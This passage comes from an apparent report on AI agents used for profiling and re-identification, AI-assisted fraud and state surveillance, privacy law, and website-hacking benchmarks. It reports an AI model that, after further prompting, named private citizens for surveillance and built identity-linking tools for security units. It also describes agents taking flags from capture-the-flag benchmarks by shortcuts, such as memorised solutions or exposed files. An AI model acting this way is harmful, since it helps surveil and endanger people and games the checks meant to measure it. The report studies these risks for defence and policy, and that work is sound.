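The extrapolated figures come from a straight line fitted to the measured ones: recall in per cent ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*), where *N* is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The line still gives a recall of about 10% with the whole world's population as candidates, which is probably more a reason to distrust the line so far from the data than a forecast.

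The classical method that Lermen and colleagues adapted from the Netflix work had a recall of 0.1% on the full pool. Their own system had a recall of 45.1%, even at a stricter precision of 99%.

### When most people have no match

In those tests, every person had a matching account somewhere in the pool. A real searcher cannot count on that, because most people on LinkedIn have never posted on Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens to precision:

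precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

π is the share of people who have a matching account. Of those people, the system matches a share *T* to the correct account and a share *M* to the wrong one. *F* is the share of people without a matching account for whom the system still proposes a match.

Suppose a system has *T* = 50%, *M* = 2% and *F* = 3%. If everyone has a match, its precision is 0.50 / 0.52, or 96%. If only one person in a hundred has a match, precision falls to about 14%, and six of every seven proposed matches are wrong. The system's rates haven't changed, but it now handles many more people who have no match, for whom it should abstain.

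A searcher can respond by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one of their systems could keep 90% precision and a recall of at least 9% even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, this requires fewer than about one wrong match per million accounts without a true match, but the researchers tested only about 5,000 such accounts, too few to establish so low a rate. A single error among them would have pushed precision below 5%, so the estimate seems to rest on the system having made none at its strictest setting. No errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about three in 5,000, at which more than 98% of the matches would be wrong.

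Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth is biased. People who link their accounts in public probably do not care much about anonymity and may give away more in their posts. Two halves of one account are also more alike than two accounts that somebody deliberately keeps separate. The researchers argue that these biases inflate recall but should not affect how often a careful attacker guesses wrongly. The claim about wrong guesses depends on how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy, which varies a good deal between models.

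### Interviews with and without known answers

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which people told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed names and some other details. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how many of the interviewees an agent could identify.

Wen and Li's first pass produced a confident answer for 124 interviews, but 60 of these answers pointed to the published dataset itself and three to businesses, leaving 61 named people. They then repeated the attempts, including on the interviews that had led back to the dataset. They generally accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, at least twice with high confidence. They ended with 43 verified matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

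"Verified" is a weaker claim here than it would be in a laboratory test, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of who the speakers were. Repetition filters out random guesses, but a model misled by the same web page four times will give the same wrong name four times. Without that list, nobody can tell how many speakers a better agent would have found, or whether a defence that lowers the number of matches has prevented correct ones or only wrong ones.

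Wen and Li therefore made a second set with known answers. They chose 822 people who introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and work, and collected facts from the web pages those people linked to. A language model wrote a fictional interview for each person, with direct identifiers removed. Wen and Li then tested 15 configurations of different models, and the best five identified the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

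The 3.4% rate for real interviews and the 48% rate for synthetic ones are not directly comparable as measures of agents' ability. The 822 people in the synthetic set all had public pages, and the model wrote their interviews from facts on those pages, so the clues in each text were already on the web. A real speaker mentions plenty of things that appear nowhere online, and may have no public page at all. Human judges could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones, scoring 49.3% over 300 judgments, but interviews can sound alike without containing equally many identifying details. The 3.4% rate might also be too low, since the strict verification could have rejected correct matches.

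The synthetic set is better suited to comparisons between people, models and defences. Averaged over the configurations, agents confidently named 51% of professors, the easiest group to identify, but only 6% of actors. A professor's subject, employer and publications may fit only one person, whereas dozens of actors share the credits of one film. This supports the objection about academics and suggests that results from studies of researchers will not carry over even to other public figures.

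Even without web access, three models that anyone can download named between 15% and 28% of the speakers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) reports higher rates for newer models working from a single text without tools. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also identified the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Someone who has published little is much safer from this kind of recognition, though perhaps not from an agent that can search the web.

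### Six causes and some attempted remedies

Chen and colleagues trace the exposure they found to six properties of public information, some of which make it easy to find. The information also persists, because archives and copies survive after the owner deletes the original. Software can read it in ways people forget, such as by extracting text from a photograph or data hidden in a file. Of the 49 images their agent collected, seven still contained hidden data, in some cases including a location.

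Other properties tie the pieces to one person. Accounts are linkable when they point to each other or share a username, and a rare name makes its owner identifiable at once. The remaining two properties produce new facts. Someone can infer beliefs that a person never stated from their likes and follows, and can combine fragments from different places to work out something like the Pettifers' Thursday evenings.

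The remedies that Chen and colleagues tested on their agent mostly failed. Instructing the models to protect privacy had no effect at nearly every stage, and at best blocked 7% of GPT-4o's reasoning steps. Such an instruction worked better for Wen and Li, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6% on 143 synthetic interviews that at least one configuration had already solved.

The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Chen and colleagues counted how often a model stopped working at each stage of profiling. Wen and Li counted correct names in the final answer, and found that a model could leave out a name it had found. When models declined to name anyone, the speaker's name had still appeared in their search results 37% of the time, and 58% of the answers described the person in some detail.

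Changing the text also made speakers harder to identify. Masking names and places, the standard way to anonymise interviews, lowered average accuracy only to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of cases. Replacing revealing details with false ones lowered accuracy to 34.2%, but it also made the interviews untrue, which defeats the purpose of publishing them for research. Wen and Li had about the same success by training a small model to find and remove the most revealing phrases.

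Chen and colleagues also recommend that publishers strip hidden data from files, avoid linking a person's accounts and print initials where a full name is unnecessary, but they did not test these measures. They helped some volunteers use their profiles as evidence when asking publishers to erase information, and the publishers removed both the original pages and copies. This is encouraging, although it depended on a friendly research team finding the pages first.

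### The person wrongly named

An agent that fails to identify someone may name somebody else instead. In Wen and Li's experiments, models sometimes had the right name in their search results but gave a different answer. In 81.6% of those cases, the answer was a specific, wrong person. Wen and Li point out that a defence that leads an agent to the wrong name therefore moves the harm to a stranger.

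Models' confidence ratings help identify correct answers, but they are more reliable for some models than for others. For the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only the answers the model marked as high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "very high" answers were right 97% of the time, but its "high" answers were right only 44% of the time. Someone who tried the tool on a few easy cases could well end up trusting both ratings.

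Even a system with good precision names many people wrongly at large scale. At the rates Lermen and colleagues measured on Hacker News, an agent given 100,000 accounts would name about 7,400 people wrongly. The real number could be much higher, because the accounts they tested were easier to identify than most.

The errors are also hard to correct. Suppose the running forum's post about a heart operation came from one of the other two cello teachers, who had just taken up running. An agent that has read the race results would wrongly attribute the post to Joan Pettifer, and give good reasons. She does not know anyone has asked, and if a rumour reaches her, she can refute it only by discussing her medical history with people who have no right to know it.

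## Harms to the people whose data is collected

The harm from an AI agent's profile of a person generally comes after the profile is finished, when somebody uses it to impersonate, deceive, find or pressure that person. People may also change what they write because they expect someone to profile them.

Most of the public evidence that people use AI for these purposes comes from companies that sell AI. Their investigators can read what a user asked for, so they can describe AI's part in an operation much better than a victim could. But they rarely learn what happened to the target, and the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable rather than typical. Such reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how often.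 They also miss almost everyone who runs an open model privately.

### Fraud and identity theft

A fraudster who has enough of someone's details can impersonate that person to a bank or phone company. The same details help fraudsters choose victims and win their trust.

Criminals have used AI to organise personal data for fraud, but the documented cases mostly involve stolen data. Anthropic (2025) reports that a criminal used Claude to analyse the output of data-stealing malware and profile the victims. Anthropic (2026) describes a French-speaking operator who worked on a shop for stolen payment cards, which listed cardholders' personal details and showed their addresses on a map. The operator also merged several leaked French datasets into one searchable service. A card number is presumably worth more to a thief when it comes with the owner's name and address, so combining data matters even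 when the data is stolen.

Other frauds do not need a profile of the victim at the start. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps, and Claude played the invented people behind about three quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 of these personas. The messages went to at least 25,000 users, an average of up to 94 each, and users had to pay to keep talking once they reached a limit. Some users told the personas about a serious illness or acute distress, so the studio did not have to search the web for these sensitive facts.

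OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that found its victims through social media adverts. The scammers aimed the adverts broadly at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, whereas a more targeted scam would have researched individuals. They then used ChatGPT to write daily reports that included an estimate of how much to take from each man.

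AI-assisted fraud is therefore well established, but none of these cases shows an agent first gathering a victim's details from public pages. The economic argument that this will happen, because slightly personalized messages cost little to produce, is still mainly a prediction.

### Targeted deception

The evidence is better for espionage, where spies want a few particular people and so have reason to research each one. The clearest case in the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a group of unknown origin that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Iranian government-backed hackers gave Gemini a target's biography and used the model to devise a persona or scenario that the target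 might respond to.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes requests to map the staff of finance, security and human resources departments at large companies. One user tried to identify the exact model of a prominent target's computer and asked for photographs of the target using it.

A profile can also help someone disguise an approach as an ordinary job offer. OpenAI banned accounts, probably in China, whose users drafted emails to American officials and analysts in the name of a consulting firm. In one case, they uploaded screenshots of a target's LinkedIn profile and had ChatGPT tailor the invitation to that person's career. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone sent the emails, and saw no sign of a reply.

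The KAIST experiment tested whether models could write convincingly in a professor's name. A real operation, which Anthropic linked to the exiled opposition group People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, went further. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from about 52,000 archived messages. The activist lost control over what was said in his name, and his contacts disclosed political opinions to strangers in a country where that can be dangerous.

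In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed hackers gain any breakthrough capability from AI. AI can still cause real harm without one, because it speeds up the research behind old forms of deception and removes the clumsy language that used to give many of them away.

### Stalking and doxxing

Doxxing is publishing someone's identifying or private details without their consent, usually so that others can harass them. Like stalking, it can lead to someone using information found online to show up at the victim's home.

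This danger predates AI. In 1999, a New Hampshire man who had been obsessed with Amy Boyer since school bought her workplace address from Docusearch, an online investigation firm, then drove there and killed her. The state's Supreme Court held in 2003 that a workplace address is not normally private, because anyone can watch a person go to work. But it held that an investigator who sells such information must still take reasonable care, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

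In 2025, a man charged in federal court in Massachusetts agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking a professor. He had used public chatbots to pose as her and invite strangers to her house. He had supplied the chatbots with her personal details, including her home address; they did not find the information for him.

AI's part in doxxing is less clear. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a website that published sensitive information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. OpenAI had already connected a site of the same name to a Chinese influence operation in 2024, but the evidence does not show that AI collected the details. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments reacting to an incident in which AI search tools had assembled information about students, and found reports of doxxing and distress. These comments on a popular post are unverified,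 and the researchers chose the incident partly because it had provoked a large reaction.

Stalkers may use agents more often than this thin record suggests, because companies' threat teams look for organised networks with many accounts and repeated patterns. A jealous former partner may ask five questions from one ordinary account, and the victim may never learn how the stalker found the new address.

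### Surveillance of critics

State surveillance is the harm with the most evidence of AI involvement. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit whose work once required many teams of analysts. With Claude's help, a single office produced thousands of investigations a month. Its files covered Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners, including some private citizens. Each file had a place for scandals and other facts that officials could use as leverage.

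Governments can use facts that look harmless elsewhere as leverage. Another operation, which Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, searched chat messages for Uyghurs and others in Syria who were short of money or separated from their families. It singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, whom China's security services can visit to put pressure on the person in Syria.

Claude refused inconsistently. It declined to write a weekly report on unrest for one user but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be intercepted, questioned or closely monitored. A local security bureau used Claude to profile activists abroad and requested the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the kind of details that organisers publish so that supporters can attend.

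In many of these operations, other software collected the posts, and Claude sorted, translated and summarised them. In a few cases, agents did more of the collecting. A Chinese police unit used Claude's coding tool to automate a browser, and an Iran-linked group built a system that started from a list of targets and used open sources to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Another user in the same region compiled a roster of US military personnel from the captions of public photographs.

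The reports do not make clear how many people were harmed as a result. These governments persecuted the same communities before language models existed, so AI may partly be replacing staff rather than helping them reach new victims. That still matters if it lets a provincial office do work that only a national agency could afford before. Banning an account may also come too late. A consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models and did not depend on Claude.

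### Loss of anonymity and self-censorship

People who post under a nickname may be asking about an illness, criticising an employer or opposing a government. Linking the account to their real name exposes everything they wrote assuming they were anonymous.

Iranian security units provide the clearest case involving AI. Anthropic found that one unit had used Claude to build tools for linking messaging accounts and phone numbers to identities, and that others then used the tools to monitor Iranians. Claude refused the units' explicit requests to profile people, but fulfilled many requests for the software. These tools differ from the re-identification agents in the previous section, which identify people from what they have written. The best evidence for that method still comes from researchers, not attackers.

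People may censor themselves even if no attack succeeds. Someone who believes that an agent could trace a post may decide not to write it, and readers lose the information it would have contained. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, expects this harm. In its July 2026 *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, the board warned that large-scale collection can create a sense of surveillance, and it mentioned in particular the use of AI models with web search to identify people who meant to speak anonymously.

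There is some evidence that people hold back online when they fear being watched. Jonathon Penney's study *Chilling Effects* (2016) found a sharp fall in views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the revelations about US surveillance in June 2013. The evidence for AI agents is weaker. The commenters in the study by Chen and colleagues expressed helplessness, but this is not evidence that they posted less. Agents also fail to name most of the anonymous people in several of the experiments, so some people may stay silent because of news about re-identification even though no agent could have found them.

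### The "already public" objection

A sceptic might accept that fraud and stalking are terrible and still deny that collecting public data does any harm. The argument has three premises:

1. Anyone may read each of the pages behind a profile.
2. Nobody can reasonably complain when a person reads, notes or passes on what anyone may read.
3. Putting permitted facts together adds only the collector's own reasoning, which is also permitted.

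If all three premises are true, compiling a profile wrongs nobody, and only the fraudster is to blame for a later fraud. The first is usually true when an agent stays on the open web, but the other two are much more doubtful.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known answer to the second premise in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in a book, *Privacy in Context* (2010). Nissenbaum argues that the norms of the setting in which people share information continue to apply to it, and that privacy consists in a flow of information that follows those norms. Chen and colleagues apply the theory to profiling and list the five elements that define a flow: the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and conditions under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

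Joan Pettifer wrote about her heart operation under a nickname while exchanging advice with other runners. If an agent sends the post to her pupils' parents under her real name, it reaches people she did not write it for, and she loses the anonymity under which she wrote it. She can object to this even though the forum had no password. Calling a running forum, a staff page and a land register all "public" obscures the fact that people expect quite different things to happen to what they disclose in each.

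Critics of this view usually object that norms are vague and can change. If everyone comes to expect agents to read everything, the old norm may disappear, and the violation with it. Nissenbaum replies that a breach of established norms is only the first sign of a problem, and that the next step is to ask whether the new flow of information serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A patients' forum works only if patients speak frankly, so there is a reason to protect it even after its users have become resigned to being watched. The reply is less helpful when people dispute a setting's purpose, as with a professional network that is partly a CV and partly a social club.

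The third premise conflicts with the idea of practical obscurity, which is that scattered records protect people because gathering them takes effort. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had requested the FBI's summary of a man's criminal record, most of which was available in theory from courts and police stations around the country. The Court ruled that the compiled summary involved a privacy interest that the scattered entries did not.

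Combining facts can also reveal new ones. For example, three web pages that are harmless on their own together suggest when the Pettifers' house is empty. A burglar who would never have compared those pages can use a one-line summary of them. The burglar commits the crime, but whoever compiled the summary made it easier, much as Docusearch did by selling an address.

One strong argument for open records is that obscurity also protects people who ought to face scrutiny. In the 1989 case, the journalists were investigating a man whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman, and the court ruled against them. Obscurity has also never protected everyone equally, since companies and rich individuals could always pay investigators. A cheap AI agent lets a local newspaper match company filings with property records to find out what a minister owns. Much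 of the research on profiling also depends on collecting public data, and a general ban on combining such data would stop that work too.

Contextual integrity can handle the minister's case because the norms for a public official differ from those for a cello teacher. But it requires judging each case separately, which is slower and less predictable than a rule that all public data is free to use. The objection refutes the view that collecting public data is always wrong. Collection can still add harm, though, because it gives the data to new recipients, makes it easier to obtain and allows new facts to be inferred, all of which affect what can happen to a person.

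### What the law says about public personal data

European law largely rejects the objection that anyone may collect personal data once it is public. The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not it is public, and anyone subject to it needs a lawful basis to collect the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes that people do not consent to scraping by putting information on an open page. The absence of a robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, does not imply consent either.

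Private organisations that scrape therefore tend to rely on the "legitimate interests" basis, which has three conditions: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The third condition takes into account what those people can reasonably expect. In the EDPB's examples, users can expect AI developers to scrape an open platform that warns them about scraping, but not one that forbids and blocks it. The board also mentions directories in which anyone can look up a name and address, because the people listed may not realise how accessible their details are.

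These guidelines are a draft, and the board invited comments until 30 October 2026, according to IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*. They concern private organisations that collect training data for AI models, not agents that look people up. But the three conditions come from the GDPR itself, so they also apply to a company that uses an agent to profile someone. Such a company may find the balancing test harder to pass than an AI developer would, because a developer can often say that it has no interest in any particular person. The GDPR gives stronger protection to data about health or political opinions, with an exception for data the person has "manifestly made public". It would be hard to say whether that exception covers Joan's post under a nickname.

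The scraping industry objects to the weight the draft gives to robots.txt. In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Hinfey argues that turning a rudimentary 30-year-old standard into a legal barrier would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Hinfey is the chief legal officer of a scraping company, but the argument has some force, since a website's owner writes the file and may not share the wishes of the people who post there. The EDPB treats the file partly as evidence of what those people expect, which seems fair if they know about the file. The EDPB also wants developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, whatever the sites' users think.

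The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic work, which partly addresses the concern about open records. It also does not apply to purely personal or household activity. It may therefore not cover a stalker who compiles a file for private use, and the victim would have to rely on criminal law. It probably does cover someone who publishes the file on the open web, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that such publication is not a household activity.

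Regulators have enforced these rules most visibly against Clearview AI, a US company that copied billions of photographs from public web pages to build a face-search service for police. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview disputes that European regulators have jurisdiction over it. In the UK, a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025.

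A court in Alberta, Canada, reached a more mixed result in 2025. It left in place an order that Clearview stop collecting images of people in the province, but found that Alberta's consent rule for public web data restricted free expression too much because the rule would also apply to ordinary search engines.

In joint statements in 2023 and 2024, data protection authorities from several continents also told social media companies and other websites to protect public personal data from unlawful scraping. *Web Scraping*, a note by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports advice from 16 authorities for sites that lawfully let others collect data. These sites can provide access through a dedicated software interface, which gives them more control and makes unauthorised scraping easier to detect.

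In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), its guidance on agents for organisations that use them to process personal data. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) notes that one difficulty is deciding who is legally responsible when an agent acts autonomously. The guidance could help when a company's recruitment agent collects too much information about an applicant's life, but it is less useful against a user who intends the harm.

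The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, and its leading scraping case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, was a dispute between two companies. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The appeal concerned only a preliminary order, so it did not make scraping legal, though people often cite it as if it did. hiQ later lost because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and it accepted a judgment of $500,000.

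LinkedIn argued that more than 50 million members used a setting that stopped the site from announcing changes to their profiles, perhaps so that their employers would not suspect them of job-hunting. The appeals court gave this argument little weight because the members had still chosen to make their profiles public. Under contextual integrity, the question would instead be whether members who show a profile to recruiters also accept that a company will analyse it for their employer.

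Some state laws give individuals more legal recourse. In 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement that gives people in Clearview's database a claim to 23% of the company's value. The lawsuits were based largely on an Illinois law about biometric data. That law covers identifiers such as face scans and fingerprints, so it would not help someone whose profile came from race results, forum posts and a school timetable.

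## Scanning websites with an agent

A conventional scanner runs checks that its makers wrote in advance, which works well on common software. But if a former pupil wrote the music school's booking system just for the school, no list of known flaws includes it, and the scanner will probably miss any flaw that depends on how this site works.

An agent can investigate the site instead. It might read the booking pages, work out that parents log in to see their children's lessons, and guess that the site does not properly check who is requesting a record. It can test the guess, read the reply and try something else if the site blocks it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, points out that an agent with a memory can keep track of what it has scanned, which hypotheses have failed and what evidence supports a finding.

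The agent may also exploit a flaw it finds, since the tools it uses to test for the flaw are often enough to copy the records. Both steps were automated before language models. Xu and colleagues trace this to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA for programs that found and exploited flaws on their own. Language models let people start such an attempt on an ordinary website with an instruction in plain English.

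Scanners are still useful because they run the same thousand checks every time at almost no cost, while an agent may skip a check or spend an hour on a bad guess. Testers can give the agent a scanner as one of its tools.

### Fifteen flaws in 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. They built working websites in a sandbox, with 15 vulnerabilities in total, and set the agent a goal for each vulnerability, such as stealing private user information. The agent did not know which vulnerability to look for. It had five attempts at each goal, with ten minutes per attempt, and they counted a success if at least one attempt worked, because an intruder needs to get in only once.

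GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws, or 73.3%. Its success rate for a single attempt was 42.7%, and it depended heavily on how difficult the researchers considered the flaw:

| Difficulty | Flaws | Exploited at least once | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 4 | 85% |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 43% |
| Hard | 5 | 2 | 8% |

GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open models exploited none. One of these, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack in about a quarter of its attempts but could not use the site's responses to complete it. GPT-4 was able to use the responses. Some of its successes took more than 40 actions, and in several cases it gave up on one approach, went back and tried another. Without background documents and detailed instructions, GPT-4 exploited only 13% of the flaws.

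Fang and colleagues then ran the agent on about 50 real websites. They left out sites that were unlikely to be vulnerable and favoured old ones that nobody seemed to maintain. The agent found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. The researchers tried to report it but could not find contact details for the site's creator.

The researchers estimated that the agent cost $9.81 per website, compared with about $80 for a human analyst. The agent's figure is its average cost per attempt, $4.19, divided by its 42.7% success rate. This is a reasonable estimate for breaking into a site known to have a flaw, averaged over easy and hard sites, but someone searching the web does not know which sites have flaws. If the agent made one attempt on each of the 50 real sites at $4.19 each, its one discovery would have cost about $210. An analyst who spent the researchers' estimate of 20 minutes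 on each site, at $50 an hour, would have cost about $830. The agent would still have been cheaper, but by a factor of four instead of eight, and neither total includes the work of choosing the sites.

### From 13% to 90%

Fang and colleagues designed their own flaws, but a year later *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) collected real ones. The benchmark includes 40 CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, from May and June 2024. All are in free, open-source web applications and have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable application in a sandbox and exploited it themselves to confirm that the task was possible. This took between 5 and 24 hours per flaw.

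Each task has two versions. In the "zero-day" version, the agent receives only the application and a list of acceptable goals, so it has to find the flaw itself. In the "one-day" version, it also receives the public description of the flaw, as an attacker would once the maker announces the flaw. The best performers were teams of agents with access to a conventional testing tool. With the description, they exploited 13% of the flaws in five attempts. An agent from an earlier benchmark exploited 2.5%.

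*CyberEvolver* (2026) lists later results on the same benchmark. The original agents scored about 8% in the zero-day version, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% in February 2026. The 90% figure comes from OpenAI's own report on the model and covers 34 of the 40 tasks.

The rise was less steep than it looks. OpenAI used the first version of CVE-Bench, and auditors later found problems in how that version measured success. The vulnerabilities in the benchmark had also been public since 2024, so the training data of a 2025 model may have included descriptions of them or the code that fixed them. But these problems probably don't explain most of an elevenfold increase, especially since tests on new targets also show rapid progress.

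Researchers have since tried to build web tests that models cannot have seen. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) uses 30 web challenges that cover 14 classes of vulnerability and have no published solutions. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compares agent frameworks on 22 web challenges and marks its data with a code to request that AI developers leave it out of training. It describes language models as relatively weak at web tasks, citing earlier studies and pilot experiments. That description is hard to reconcile with the strongest models' results by the time the paper appeared in April 2026.

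A low score can also mislead, because a test cannot show whether an agent could exploit a flaw if the agent never finds the vulnerable page. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tests the two skills separately by giving agents correct information about the target, so that early mistakes do not affect the rest of the attempt. The paper compares five open-source agents on 50 web vulnerabilities. Designs that divided the work between several agents did better on flaws that took many steps to exploit, while a single agent did better on those that took few. An agent that looks harmless in an end-to-end test could therefore become much more dangerous if a person or an ordinary scanner points it to the right page.

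### What a captured flag proves

Many of these tests are "capture the flag" challenges. The designers hide a piece of text, the flag, in the target, and an agent passes by submitting it. The flag is easy to check, but an agent can get it without carrying out the attack the designers intended. It might find the flag in an exposed file, look up a published solution or remember one from training.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, measured how often this happens. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, in 1,435 attempts. Two language models then labelled every step in the record of each attempt and identified the first real exploit, if there was one. A flag counted as earned if the exploit came before the flag appeared. Security researchers checked a sample of 92 attempts without seeing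 the verdicts and agreed with 93.5% of the "earned" verdicts and 86.7% of the verdicts that no exploit had taken place.

Depending on the benchmark, real exploits accounted for only 62% to 87% of the flags. Counting only those lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking. A small lead on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is better at breaking in.

But models rarely cheated from memory. Human reviewers examined the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning and attributed nine of them to memory. They judged that the model had worked out 115 of the others. Working out a flag is a fair way to solve a cryptography puzzle, for example, even though it does not count as an observed attack. So the true share of earned flags is probably somewhat higher than the headline figure. The share for web challenges may also differ, because only some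 of the challenges concerned websites.

How much the shortcuts matter depends on whether a score is meant to measure an agent's skill or the danger it poses. Remembering a published solution won't help an agent on an unfamiliar site, so success of that kind overstates the danger. Finding a secret in an exposed file takes little skill, but real sites also leave secrets exposed, and an easy theft does just as much harm to the people whose data is in the file.

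Milner and colleagues also found that the agents spent 52% of their steps on gathering information and 15% on exploitation. Most of an intruding agent's activity would therefore look much like an ordinary scan, or even like browsing.

### A company network without a planted route

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a harder test on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. The network was new, so the models could not have memorised a published solution, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that they had no internet access to look for one. The test measures general skill at intrusion, and attacking websites is only part of that skill.

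AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Two of the three models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
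| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours mentioned in Constantin's headline and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it is reliable on this network, though this result is statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%.

According to AISI, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. This ability distinguishes an agent from a scanner, and GPT-4 showed a much weaker form of it in 2024.

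The result doesn't show that the models could break into a typical company unnoticed. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can ask these models to do. Still, AISI regards the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more than this test required.

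In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that, on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

These capabilities have improved faster than AISI expected. AISI estimates the length of the security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or slightly less than a threefold increase each year.

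### Owners and hired testers

Website owners can run the same agents on their own sites, with some advantages over an intruder. An owner can give the agent the site's source code and a working login, have it test a copy to avoid breaking the live site, and run it again after every change. A company that could previously afford one test a year by human testers could have an agent look for new flaws every week.

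Software makers already seem to be finding many more flaws in this way. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the maintainers of Linux, the widely used open-source operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with making it faster to find and fix flaws. When the maker of a popular web product fixes a flaw, thousands of site owners do not have to find it themselves.

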